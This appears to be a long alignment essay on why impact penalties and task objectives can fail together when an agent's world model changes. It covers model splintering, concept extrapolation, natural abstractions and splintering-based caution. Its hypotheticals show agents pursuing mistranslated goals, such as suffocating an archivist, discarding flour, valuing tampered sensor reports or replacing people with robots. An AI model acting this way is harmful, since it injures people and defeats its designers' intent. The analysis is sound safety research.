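A map can also be wrong. Suppose the storeroom agent's new model describes powders by grain size and density, and its map labels flour as dust and dust as flour. Removing the dust should earn 10 points, removing the flour should incur a penalty of 20, and either job loses 1 point for effort.

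| Map for the objective | Map for the penalty | Score for removing the dust | Score for removing the flour | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 9 | −21 | Remove the dust |
| Swapped | Correct | −1 | −11 | Do nothing |
| Correct | Swapped | −11 | −1 | Do nothing |
| Swapped | Swapped | −21 | 9 | Remove the flour |

If only one term uses the wrong map, the two terms conflict and the agent does nothing. If both use it, they agree again, but the penalty now protects the dust, and the agent throws out the flour for the same score it would have earned by doing the job properly. The main advantage of a shared translation is therefore that it repairs both terms if it is right, but a wrong one misdirects both in the same way.

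### Armstrong's account of splintering

De Blanc's φ gives a translation for every new state, even one that resembles nothing in the old model. Armstrong's account of model splintering allows for cases with no single translation.

He describes a model as a set of features F, a set of environments E, and probabilities Q. Features are properties such as temperature or colour. An environment is a combination of feature values for which the model is supposed to work, so the environments of Newtonian mechanics exclude speeds close to that of light. Q gives the probability of some facts about an environment given others. This description covers both gas laws and models that predict an agent's next observation.

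A refinement is a better model, with features F*, environments E* and probabilities Q*, that still covers everything the old one covered. A map q takes some of the new environments back to old ones, and every old environment must have at least one new counterpart. In the gas example, q drops the volume of the molecules. Once q has translated them, the new probabilities must be at least as good as the old ones in accuracy, simplicity or some mixture of the two.

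A reward function R carries over to the refined model as any function R* that gives the old answers wherever q applies:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

Armstrong calls this a refactoring. It has the same limitation as de Blanc's map, because within the old territory R* can't depend on anything q discards. Outside that territory, the equation doesn't constrain R*, which is where splintering can occur.

He illustrates it with an old example of Yudkowsky's, in which a factory sorts "rubes", which are red, smooth, dark cubes, from "bleggs", which are blue, furry, egg-shaped and glow in the dark. A reward function written in terms of colour counts the red objects. A refined model that also includes texture, shape and glow allows many refactorings of this function. One counts smooth objects, another counts cubes, and a third gives a quarter of a point for each of the four rube features. They all agree as long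 as the features go together. But a red, dark, furry cube scores 1 if the function counts red objects, 0 if it counts smooth objects, and 0.75 if it scores all four features. One such object is enough to make the refactorings disagree, even if the factory also handles a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs.

Refactorings can always disagree, because someone could define a reward that counts every red object except one particular object. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, meaning those that are simple to state in the new features. A refinement splinters the reward unless there is exactly one natural refactoring, within some tolerated error. New features don't always splinter the reward. If the refined model only adds reddish purple and bluish purple, and every reddish-purple object is otherwise an ordinary rube, the natural refactorings still agree.

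Nothing in these definitions requires R to be a goal, so a penalty can splinter in the same way. Armstrong also proposes something close to an impact penalty. An AI that learns to tell happy people from sad ones might replace them all with smiling robots, because everyone in its training data was human and it never learned that this mattered. He suggests adding a term that favours environments resembling the training data:

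R(e) + α · log Q(e)

where α sets the strength. (His main version instead multiplies log Q by the gap between the reward and its maximum, so it would disappear for any plan that earned the maximum reward.)

In the archive, if the agent only translates this term, log Q still depends on just the four old variables, so replacing the air with nitrogen incurs no penalty. But the agent could recompute the probabilities in the refined model. The air in practically every archive in its training data was about a fifth oxygen, so a room of pure nitrogen might get a probability of one in a million. The logarithm of that is about −14, compared with nearly 0 for ordinary air. A penalty on unusual environments can therefore reflect a new distinction that a translated penalty would not, if the agent can reinterpret its old data in terms of the new features.

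Armstrong thinks the term is almost certainly too restrictive. Every moment after training counts as unusual if time is a feature, and so does any person who lacks a trait shared by everyone in the training data. He would add more good and bad examples and let designers exempt chosen features. He hopes similar learning could deal with Krakovna's conveyor belt, since an agent with enough examples would learn that people usually eat sushi and that vases usually stay whole. The penalty would then contain information about what people normally do, which departs from the early hope that it could work without human values.

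### Extending the purpose of a penalty

Armstrong and Gorman's remedy for model splintering is called concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from one context and extend it safely to a more general one. In episode 18 of AXRP (2022), Armstrong compared it with what physicists did when they gave up the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Not all the physics they had based on it was wrong, but they had to find a new framework and extend the old results into it.

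Armstrong and Gorman claim that this would help nearly every approach to AI safety, including low-impact methods. Their example is attainable utility preservation, whose formula may not limit an agent's power in unusual situations. They argue that an agent that could extend the concept of "limiting power" or "minimising side effects" to those situations would be a low-impact AI.

Armstrong and Gorman want to extend the purpose behind the formula, which requires more than de Blanc's translation. That translation would keep the formula and supply it with translated states, but even a perfectly translated attainable utility penalty would allow an agent to start a second program that gains power on its behalf. The formula doesn't contain its purpose, so the agent would have to learn that purpose from examples or from people. Armstrong and Gorman's claim seems right as a conditional, but they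 come close to saying that an agent which correctly understood low impact in every situation would have a low impact.

### The CoinRun experiment

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested concept extrapolation on a goal in *CoinRun*, a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place, and the agents received no reward.

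An ordinary agent, trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, learned to go right. In one test level it ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall. It still got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a simple policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%.

The other agent used ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation"). It explored 50 of the new levels, recorded the first 50 steps of each and compared the images with those from training. It used this comparison to produce two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two. In another version, a person looked at one typical picture for each candidate and chose the correct reward function, and the agent then trained on it for 100,000 steps.

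| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the crude policy |
|---|---|---|
| Crude policy | 55.50% | – |
| Ordinary agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, one choice by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 |

This is a real improvement for a single human choice. With that help, the agent would turn back for a coin it had passed, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained with rewards on randomly placed coins, so it is hard to tell how many of those failures came from a wrong goal and how many from monsters and lava. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result hard to check. According to Fortune (2023), Armstrong saw good progress with half as many new levels, and his company, Aligned AI, was aiming for a system that needs none.

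The company also set a similar problem with photographs. In the labelled photos, smiling faces always had the word "HAPPY" written across them and the others had "SAD". An algorithm had to use additional, unlabelled photos to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words. When only 10% of the unlabelled photos had mismatched faces and words, the best method in the company's comparison scored 92.5%, while mostly random behaviour can score 75%. A commenter objected that this looked more like sorting photos into clusters than coping with a new situation, and that an algorithm prepared for every possible split would need more than two classifiers.

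Both experiments involve splintering in Armstrong's broad sense, because features that used to occur together stopped doing so. Neither tested an impact penalty, and in both the designers knew in advance which two features would separate. A penalty would probably be a harder case, because in ordinary training an agent that displaces few objects also removes few options and provokes few complaints, so many different penalties would fit the same data. Those penalties would differ mainly in disasters, and the training data should contain few or no examples of those.

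### Rescuing a goal

Yudkowsky argues that people facing this problem should usually keep what they valued and identify it in the new model. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he imagines that people value warmth for its own sake and want the world itself to be warm. Physicists then show that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He advises people to conclude that heat was made of parts all along, and to value the moving particles as they used to value warmth, rather than despair that the universe contains no real heat. If X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y takes X's place in the utility function.

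He presents this as a claim about what one should do, since physics can't settle the matter. A person who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one who cared about moving particles, and neither would want to become the other. He appeals to people who haven't made up their minds, arguing that it isn't very sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. An AI agent with only a formula has no undecided intuitions to appeal to. If its atom-based penalty becomes zero, consistency gives it no reason to object, so designers would have to build in the default.

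The default also has exceptions. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers along with that of fireplaces, they would discover that the two are different things and might decide to value both or only one. In a more awkward case, people have an explicit theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and that this fluid makes warmth good. When caloric turns out not to exist, they could look for the closest thing to it, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky finds it more appealing to go back to the feeling that came before the theory and attach that to the motion of particles.

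Designers of impact penalties may face the same choice. "Total movement of atoms" is a theory about what makes a disturbance large. If physics replaces atoms, the agent could look for the closest substitute or go back to the designers' reason for measuring atoms. Going back is safer if the theory was a poor one, as it was in the example of the slightly off-balance Earth. But the agent has only the theory, not the reason behind it, and a translation procedure that works from the formula alone can't do what Yudkowsky recommends in the caloric case.

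### A distance that works in any model

Yudkowsky sets a stricter requirement for impact penalties than translation. The measure of distance must work directly in whatever model the agent uses, including the crude models of early development, so that engineers can observe how the penalty works.

Yudkowsky asks for a distance that obeys the standard mathematical rules, one of which is that only identical outcomes have a distance of zero. A translated penalty breaks this rule whenever φ merges two states. In the case of the archive, Yudkowsky's distance would have to be positive for replacing oxygen with nitrogen, even though the designers had never heard of either.

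The distance would also have to give a positive but much smaller number for replacing the carbon-12 in a pencil with carbon-14. Counting displaced molecules won't achieve this, because replacing the oxygen in a small room moves far fewer atoms than rearranging a warehouse full of sand. The distance would need to account for what depends on what, and perhaps for what people care about. If such a distance existed, it would solve more of the problem than translation can, but translation at least has a worked example.

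### What fixes the right translation

All these proposals need a way to choose when several translations fit the old data. De Blanc's criterion uses only how states change and what sensor readings they produce, which isn't always enough. Suppose an agent has a sealed tub that it can't open, containing either flour or dust, and the two powders weigh the same. Both models have a state for each possibility, with identical sensor readings and matching transitions. A map that sends flour to flour and dust to dust then gets the same score as a map that swaps them. Only the utility function treats the two states differently, and the criterion doesn't use it. In practice, some future experiment would probably tell flour from dust, but the map has to be right before the agent acts on it.

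Armstrong relies on simplicity to narrow the choice, and he acknowledges the "weaselly terms" in his definition. What counts as simple depends on the features in the new model, such as whether it uses temperature or the deviation from a standard temperature. CoinRun is evidence against relying heavily on simplicity, because the simpler goal, "go to the right", was the wrong one.

The order of the changes matters too. In one of Armstrong's examples, all the red objects in training are cubes and all the blue ones are eggs, but the agent's model includes only colour, and its reward counts red objects. The agent then moves to a wider world where colour and shape vary independently. Since it knows only about colour, the natural extension is to keep counting red objects, and this still seems natural when it later learns about shape. But if it had compared the final model directly with its training,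 it would have found that the reward might equally well have been about cubes. The small steps hid this ambiguity, so Armstrong recommends comparing every new model with the original training model. An agent that translated its impact penalty and its task objective step by step could resolve an ambiguity like this in each of them without anybody noticing.

People can sometimes supply the missing information, as the person who chose the coin did. Yudkowsky points out that the agent must be able to find them to ask. If it has defined its programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may be unable to identify them. People may also have no answer. Armstrong's example is honour, which once seemed to be a single thing and now looks like a mixture of reputation, integrity, chastity, vengeance and more. A Victorian who had told an AI to increase honour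 would have had to make a new decision about which of these to keep.

Armstrong doesn't think this makes the approach hopeless. Designers need a translation only for the next few models the agent will adopt, not one that works in every possible universe, and he suggests that low-impact methods may need to resolve only some of the ambiguities. That is plausible for a penalty that has to distinguish dusting a shelf from flattening a city, because most translations that fit the old data would probably agree on that distinction.

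This view is less plausible for harms that look small in the old concepts. A forum post on the related problem of extracting answers from a predictive model describes an operation that turns a dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ works, and a vet who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would find nothing wrong. The dog then starves, because its body can't use any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would be harmless. The post argues that an agent could tell which change mattered only if it knew what people want from dogs and diamonds. Commenters replied that the agent needn't classify every case. It could mark the mirrored dog as ambiguous and choose only plans that leave the dog clearly healthy. But the agent would first have to recognise the mirrored dog as a doubtful case, and in the old concepts it is a healthy dog that has hardly changed. The translated objective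 would count the operation as a success, and the translated penalty would be close to zero.

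## Whether useful concepts survive a change of model

The concept "flour" can be translated into a new model only if that model still distinguishes flour from other things. The storeroom agent's new model merged flour with dust, and the atom-based penalty dropped to zero because the agent's model no longer included atoms. The view that one change breaks both the penalty and the objective depends on such losses being fairly common.

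John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, holds that very different minds tend to arrive at the same useful concepts, which would make such losses rare. He set out this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). In the comments on that post, he gives the example of people who looked at wood under a microscope and found cells. They had learned something new about trees, and most of what they already knew still applied, so they didn't decide that the things were "cell-trees" instead of trees.

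### What the hypothesis claims

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. *Abstractability* means that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. *Human-compatibility* means that these summaries are the concepts people already use. *Convergence* means that many kinds of learning systems learn roughly the same summaries. If all three hold, an agent that finds a better model of a bakery should still have a concept very close to "flour".

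Part of his case for short summaries comes from chaos. Suppose balls bounce around in a box without losing energy. If you are slightly unsure where each ball is, your uncertainty grows with every collision until you know nothing useful about their positions. You still know the number of balls, their total energy and the size of the box, because collisions don't change these. Those three facts are all you have for predicting the box's effect on its surroundings. Chaos caused problems for impact measures that count physical differences, since every action eventually disturbs everything, but it helps here because it wipes out details that two world models might otherwise describe differently.

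A commenter under the post accepted that short, useful summaries exist but doubted that there is only one good set of them. An objective and a penalty both need there to be only one, because otherwise an agent could replace one useful set with another. Another commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow a voyage by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it may not exist. The navigators found maps drawn from above very hard to understand. Both groups had human brains but used different tools, and an AI agent with new tools or a new job might reorganise its concepts just as thoroughly.

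The forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* limits the claim further. Its version of the hypothesis covers only systems that learn from similar data under similar constraints, such as limited computing power. A system that could model every detail of the world would not need summaries. So an agent that becomes much more powerful has less reason to keep its old concepts, though no real agent could track every molecule in a bakery.

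### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell turn part of the hypothesis into a theorem. They ask when a latent variable in one model is certain to be recoverable from another model. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas.

An informal introduction, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, starts with two pictures, Alice's and Bob's, that have only some green lines in common. Once you have the green lines, the rest of Alice's picture tells you nothing more about Bob's. You can also find all the green lines in either picture alone. A natural latent is a variable with both of these properties. For two observations X₁ and X₂ and a latent variable Λ, the conditions are

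mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means Λ explains the whole connection between the two observations. Redundancy means you can work out Λ from either observation alone, using a function f₁ or f₂.

Let Λ_old be a variable in an agent's old model, and let Λ_new be the latent variables of its new model. If Λ_old is redundant and Λ_new mediates, then Λ_new determines Λ_old. This is because, given Λ_new, the observations X₁ and X₂ are independent, but Λ_old can still be calculated from either one alone, and the two results always match. Independent quantities can match every time only if neither can vary, so Λ_old can have only one value once Λ_new is known.

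No condition weaker than redundancy would guarantee that Λ_old survives in every possible new model. One new model could explain the connection between X₁ and X₂ by storing all of X₁ as its latent variable, and another could store all of X₂, so Λ_old has to be readable from either one alone.

Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If each observation leaves ε_red bits of uncertainty about the old variable, and the new model's mediation is off by ε_med bits, then the new model leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the old variable.

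### Two kinds of coin

Suppose a mint makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. You take a coin and flip it in two batches. The kind of coin mediates between the batches, because once you know the kind, the results of one batch don't help you predict the other. Whether the kind is redundant depends on the size of the batches.

| Flips in each batch | Chance that a batch's majority points to the wrong kind | Uncertainty about the kind after one batch | Most uncertainty that a new model can leave |
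|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 11 | 0.03% | 0.0015 bits | 0.003 bits |

The last column assumes that the new model completely explains the connection between the batches. For example, it might classify coins by which of the mint's six machines stamped them, without using the two kinds. With eleven flips in each batch, you must still be able to infer the kind from the machine almost perfectly, or the model couldn't explain why the batches agree. The theorem guarantees almost nothing when each batch has only one flip, since you started with only one bit of uncertainty about the kind.

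Wentworth and Lorell's example uses a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with two batches of 1,000 flips. The concept is which side comes up more often. One batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, so any model that fully explains the flips leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Most of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of coins whose chance of heads is within about 0.03 of 0.5, for which the majority is close to a toss-up. The guarantee is an average over cases weighted by their probability under the models, so a concept can carry over well on average and still be nearly useless in rare cases. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan may seek out those cases.

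### When the theorem applies

The theorem requires the old and new models to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Agents usually change their models to predict better, but the models need to agree only about some part of the world. For example, general relativity makes nearly the same predictions as Newton's theory where gravity is weak and things move slowly.

The two models must also divide the world into the same observations. *Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023), a review of Wentworth's research programme, gives the example of two particles that are either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. If the observations are the particles' positions, you can learn the side from either one, so the side is redundant. But the particles can be described equally well by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and then the redundancy disappears.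 A change of concepts might include this kind of change in variables. Sensors could help, because readings from two cameras remain two separate observations whatever the agent believes about physics.

Because the new model must explain the whole connection, whether the storeroom agent could lose "flour" depends on what it has to predict. If it has to predict both how the powder in a sack looks on camera and how the bread made from it turns out, a model with only "fine powder" fails the mediation condition, because it can't explain why the look of the powder predicts the bread. But a cleaning agent may never have to predict bread. If it observes only how powder moves in air and water, where flour and dust behave alike, it doesn't need to distinguish them, and the theorem allows the new model to merge them. Designers could make this less likely by having the agent predict things that depend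 on whatever the penalty should protect.

An impact penalty may fail even if its concepts carry over perfectly to the new model. Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's main examples of a natural latent, because you can determine it from any reasonably large chunk of a gas, and distant chunks are nearly independent once you know it. It would survive the discovery of oxygen and nitrogen. But a penalty on the old gas variables would still be zero if the agent filled the archive with nitrogen and killed the archivist. The theorem covers concepts that the designers already had, and preventing this death requires a new one that distinguishes oxygen from nitrogen.

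Jenner and his co-authors also raise the problem that a model can contain information without making it usable. Some functions are easy to compute and scramble a number so that the result determines the original, but recovering the original is practically impossible. In the same way, a new model might determine how much flour is in the room without having any variable that a penalty could use. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents who share natural latents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

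### Evidence from trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell also point to similarities between trained neural networks, including those behind the "Platonic representation hypothesis" that Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the hypothesis as the idea that images, texts and sounds are partial views of one underlying reality, and that networks represent that reality in increasingly similar ways as they grow and improve. Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether different networks place the same items close together.

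Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent similarity between networks came from their size. A wider network uses more numbers to represent each item, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated networks. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks, which have more layers, have more chances of a good match by luck.

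To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions in a set of 1,024 captioned pictures, which broke the link between picture and text, and counted only similarity above the level that chance produced in the shuffled data. They applied this to 204 pairs of one vision network and one language network, and tested whether similarity still rose with the language network's ability.

| Measure of similarity | Correlation with ability before the correction | Correlation after it |
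|---|---|---|
| Overall structure (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Overall shape (Procrustes distance) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The neighbour measure finds the ten pictures that the vision network places closest to a given picture, and the ten captions that the language network places closest to that picture's caption. It then counts how many items appear on both lists. Chance would give an overlap of about 1%. The trend remained after the correction, and a smaller test with videos gave a similar result. But the networks matched only in which items were neighbours, not in how far apart they were.

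That difference could matter for impact penalties. An objective that depends on whether something is a diamond may need only the right neighbours, since a network should place a new diamond among other diamonds, but a penalty has to measure how far one state is from another. If distances vary this much between networks, engineers can't expect distances taken from one network to keep their meaning in the next. The analogy is loose, though, because the experiment compared pictures with captions, not outcomes with a baseline.

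Other evidence also only partly supports the hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what the networks are supposed to converge to. Jenner and colleagues reviewed older studies and found that image networks often develop similar features and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But in a 2023 study of a small algebra task, networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations.

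These comparisons between separate networks test only indirectly what happens inside one agent as it learns. An agent that continues from its old weights might keep more of its concepts than two separately trained networks share. But a strong vision network can resemble a strong language network even if neither has kept the concepts of its weaker predecessor. An impact penalty also needs a network that predicts the effects of actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such networks as largely unexplored.

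### Present, but in the wrong place

Similarity scores show, at best, that a concept is still present in a network. For an objective or a penalty to work, the concept must also cover the right things in unusual cases, and the objective or penalty must have a working connection to it. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Suppose engineers retrain the storeroom agent, and afterwards it can still tell flour from dust. Its concept of flour may have become "edible powder", which covers every sack of flour in the room today but also includes icing sugar and excludes mouldy flour. Or the agent may have kept exactly the old concept but moved it from variable 12 to variable 40. If variable 12 now holds the humidity, a penalty that still reads variable 12 will penalize changes in humidity instead of changes to the flour.

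Wentworth claims that natural concepts are roughly discrete, meaning that no other natural concept lies very close to the one you have in mind. A rough indication would then be enough to pick out the right one, which might explain how people can learn words from each other without an enormous number of examples. Jenner and colleagues illustrate the claim with a rotating gear. Its speed and its temperature are natural concepts, but "three times the speed plus twice the temperature" isn't, although you could calculate it just as reliably from any part of the gear. They point out that the mathematics so far doesn't explain why, because it identifies all the redundant information together without dividing it into separate concepts.

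Some boundaries also depend on what people want. A commenter on Wentworth's post mentions that American law used to give landowners everything above their land, to an indefinite height. This caused no difficulty until aeroplanes arrived, when the law had to change so that landowners couldn't block flights. People decided where ownership should end based on how much they valued fast travel, not on the shape of the airspace, and an agent with only the old definition couldn't have worked that out. Whether carbon-14 diamonds count as diamonds is the same kind of question.

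*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses what philosophers call the disjunction problem to examine how a concept connects to the world. If a state in someone's brain responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights, does it represent horses or "horses or cows on dark nights"? The paper argues that the similarity measures behind the Platonic hypothesis can't answer such questions, because they only measure how representations vary together. Two networks could respond the same way to every test picture and still both mistake cows for horses in the dark. A high similarity score therefore can't show that a penalty on harm to horses still refers to horses.

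### Whether low impact has a simple core

If "low impact" were a natural concept, an agent might keep it through a change of model even if every formula for it failed. Yudkowsky hopes for something like this in Arbital's entry on low impact. A list of bad effects would be long and reflect many human values, but "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that an agent could learn from a manageable amount of training. Engineers might then be able to train an AI to make low-impact plans without defining the concept, though he finds that prospect rather nerve-racking.

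Yudkowsky's own examples make the core look less simple. An AI that paints all cars pink will cause people to notice that their cars are pink, and it shouldn't try to prevent this. If it paints them with self-replicating nanomachines, those may go on copying themselves after the last car is finished, which it certainly should prevent. Both are further effects of the completed job, and the obvious way to tell them apart is by whether people are happy with them. Yudkowsky considers a more neutral test, which is whether an effect is typical of the ways the job could be done. Most ways of painting a car let people see the colour, and very few involve replicating machines. But people would want an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant to err on the side of releasing less radioactivity than is typical. He suggests that the measure could still be useful if each job had only a few acceptable further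 effects, which designers could list as exceptions.

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their conditions to impact, but the redundancy condition is easy to apply. A warehouse fire leaves smoke over the town, an insurance claim and a gap in the street. You could learn about the fire from any of these, so information about it is highly redundant. The widow's lost bathwater leaves little trace outside her mind, and the mirrored dog looks like any other dog until it starves. Concepts of large-scale destruction therefore seem more likely to survive a change of model than a general concept of side effects.

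The baseline does worse on the redundancy condition, because you can infer from the smoke that the warehouse burned, but not whether it would have burned if the agent had done nothing. A comparison with the baseline can go wrong even if the concepts don't change. Armstrong noticed a case in which two AIs share a job, and each would finish it alone if the other stopped. Each AI compares the result with what would have happened without its own work and concludes that it had almost no impact, though together they may have changed a great deal.

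Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, propose a different core, the idea of not getting in the way of other goals. If your only goal is to bake one cake, you don't mind if the oven melts afterwards. But if you go out to get cocoa powder for the cake, you have to avoid smashing the eggs on your way. A restaurant cook doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so she should leave clean plates and counter space for the other cooks. If most goals in the wider world depend on the same few things, an agent that never gets in the way of those things would leave most people's plans intact, whatever those plans are. "Not getting in the way" might then be a natural concept, because it would concern things that matter to many agents in many places.

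Commenters noticed that this is close to attainable utility preservation, and some of the objections are similar. One expected such an agent to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost any goal. Someone replied that the agent's constraints would forbid this wherever it interfered with other goals, but called the whole idea a "hand-wavy mental picture" at this stage. The first commenter also pointed out that the cooks all work for the same restaurant. Wentworth and Lorell admit that a cook who cares only about the restaurant might happily ruin a taxi driver's day in another city. The widow's case has a similar problem, because hardly any other goal depends on her bathwater.

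Designers who want a durable task objective can choose one that fits a natural concept. Diamond is a good candidate, since you can tell from any chip of the stone what the rest is made of. Designers have less choice with the penalty, which must cover whatever else might go wrong. A simple physical goal therefore seems more likely than "impact" to survive a change of model. If the goal is vaguer, the penalty could outlast it. A commenter under Wentworth's original post expected "tree" to be a more natural concept than "justice", because our idea of justice depends on human instincts with a long and accidental history. An AI tasked with increasing justice might lose its objective well before it lost a penalty for burning down warehouses.

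## Whether the change can be noticed in time

An agent that has lost its concept of flour, or of justice, may still avoid doing harm if it stops or asks somebody before acting on the broken objective and penalty. This requires the agent or its operators to notice the change in its concepts before it carries out a bad plan.

### Splintering as a reason for caution

Stuart Armstrong thinks an agent can use model splintering to judge when to be careful, which other cautious designs don't do well. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of its actions. A pessimistic agent judges each plan by its worst result across the models the agent finds plausible, and a parameter β sets how many models count as plausible. The designer can't tell from q or β when the agent needs more caution than usual. Armstrong would have the agent become conservative when its reward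 function has several natural versions in the new model, and very conservative when the function splinters a lot. These are also good times for the agent to ask for human feedback if it needs feedback but can't ask all the time.

His basic definition is yes-or-no, but he suggests replacing it with a degree of splintering, based on how far the natural versions disagree. The same test works for a single feature, because whether the feature applies can serve as a small reward function. A model splinters if at least one of its features does. For example, total rest mass splinters in the move from Newton's physics to special relativity, where the rest masses of the parts no longer have to add up to the rest mass of the whole.

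The test also works on an impact penalty. In the archive with the fire risk, the old penalty covered the amount of gas in the room, and the agent then learned about oxygen and nitrogen. Two natural versions of the penalty would measure the share of all gas lost and the share of oxygen lost. Both give the same result throughout training, because the air always had the same composition.

| Plan | Share of gas lost | Share of oxygen lost | Disagreement |
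|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump out a tenth of the air | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Replace the air with nitrogen | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The disagreement is largest for the plan that would suffocate the archivist, which the translated penalty missed completely. Armstrong compares his approach to inverse reward design, a method that collects all the reward functions compatible with the training signal and judges each plan by the lowest reward any of them gives. For a penalty, that means using the highest value. The agent would then leave the air alone, although nobody had told it about suffocation.

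A comparison with the training data can even reveal a feature that everyone overlooked during training. In Yudkowsky's factory example, every red cube in training contains palladium and every blue egg contains vanadium, but neither the AI nor its supervisor has looked inside. Later the AI learns about the metals and finds many red cubes filled with vanadium. If it then checks its training data for the metals, it finds that the reward might have been about the metal, and that the new cubes are unlike anything it was trained on.

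Armstrong applies the same idea to an agent that might tamper with its sensors. Its model could have five features for the objects and five for what its detectors report about them. In training the two sets always match, so the agent may have learned to value the reports. Once its model includes situations where they differ, the reward splinters, and the agent can ask which set its designers meant.

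In all these examples, the model gains distinctions. The storeroom agent lost one when it merged flour and dust into "fine powder". That change isn't a refinement in Armstrong's sense, because a sack of fine powder can't translate back into both a sack of flour and a sack of dust. If engineers kept the old model, they can run a second test by checking that each old situation still has its own counterpart in the new model. The merger fails this test immediately.

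A commenter on Armstrong's proposal suggested that people tend to feel surprised and confused when they have to refine their model of something, and torn when their values splinter. We would want a human assistant to ask for help in either state, so perhaps we should build something similar into an AI. I like this comparison for cases where a concept splits, but the storeroom agent merged its concepts because its predictions stayed good, so it had nothing to be surprised about.

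### What an ideal Bayesian agent doesn't notice

Many theories of AI start from an ideal agent with a complete set of hypotheses and treat real agents as approximations of it. Armstrong objects that this hides the most important step here, going from one imperfect model to the next. AIXI, for example, moves from classical to quantum physics by reweighting its programs, as it does after every observation, so nothing in the algorithm marks this shift as unusual.

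Suppose such an agent gives classical physics a probability of 99% and quantum physics 1%, then sees a result that is 1,000 times as likely under quantum physics. The probability of classical physics falls to about 9%. The update is identical if the agent is 99% sure that its keys are in the left-hand drawer and sees something 1,000 times as likely if they are in the right-hand one. However, only the physics update could leave the agent with a model that has no atoms for an atom-based penalty to measure.

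An alarm that responds to large updates would therefore go off for the keys as well as for the physics. It could also miss the physics if the evidence arrived gradually. Ten results that are each twice as likely under quantum physics would together shift the odds by a factor of 1,024, slightly more than the single dramatic result, but no single update would be large.

A prior over physical theories doesn't determine what an agent's old goals imply about a feature its earlier model lacked. This matters for the possible objection that a Bayesian agent with a rich enough set of hypotheses needs no alarm, because it has already considered quantum physics. Armstrong accepts that we can always describe a change of concepts this way afterwards, but he considers the description misleading because the earlier model lacked the feature and somebody has to decide how the old goals apply to it.

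To notice the change, engineers have to add a comparison that prediction doesn't require. It would compute the objective and the penalty under the old model and the new one, and report where the natural versions disagree. For AIXI, they would first have to find the atoms inside arbitrary programs, which the diamond maximiser's designers could not do. An agent with readable features would be much easier to check.

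### Missed changes and false alarms

Koen Holtman, whose own proposal attaches the reward to fixed sensor readings, raised a more practical objection in reply to Armstrong. Machine learning already has many measures of uncertainty that could detect this kind of split, and many possible responses, such as asking a supervisor, slowing down or staying out of that part of the environment. Holtman thinks these measures are great for suppressing all kinds of failures, but that anyone who expects a guarantee that the agent will detect every unknown danger in advance "will be disappointed".

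Armstrong replied that he was thinking more about how an agent could get through these situations automatically, ideally without anyone having to switch it off. Detection would be part of that process and would be a matter of degree. This is a reasonable design principle, since an agent can slow down a little for a small disagreement and stop for a large one. But it doesn't answer Holtman's point, because an agent can also underestimate the disagreement. If the archive agent had never learned about oxygen, it would have had only one version of the penalty, and the disagreement would have been 0.

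A more sensitive alarm also produces more false alarms. Armstrong's definition allows some error between the natural versions, so a designer has to choose how much disagreement should set off the alarm.

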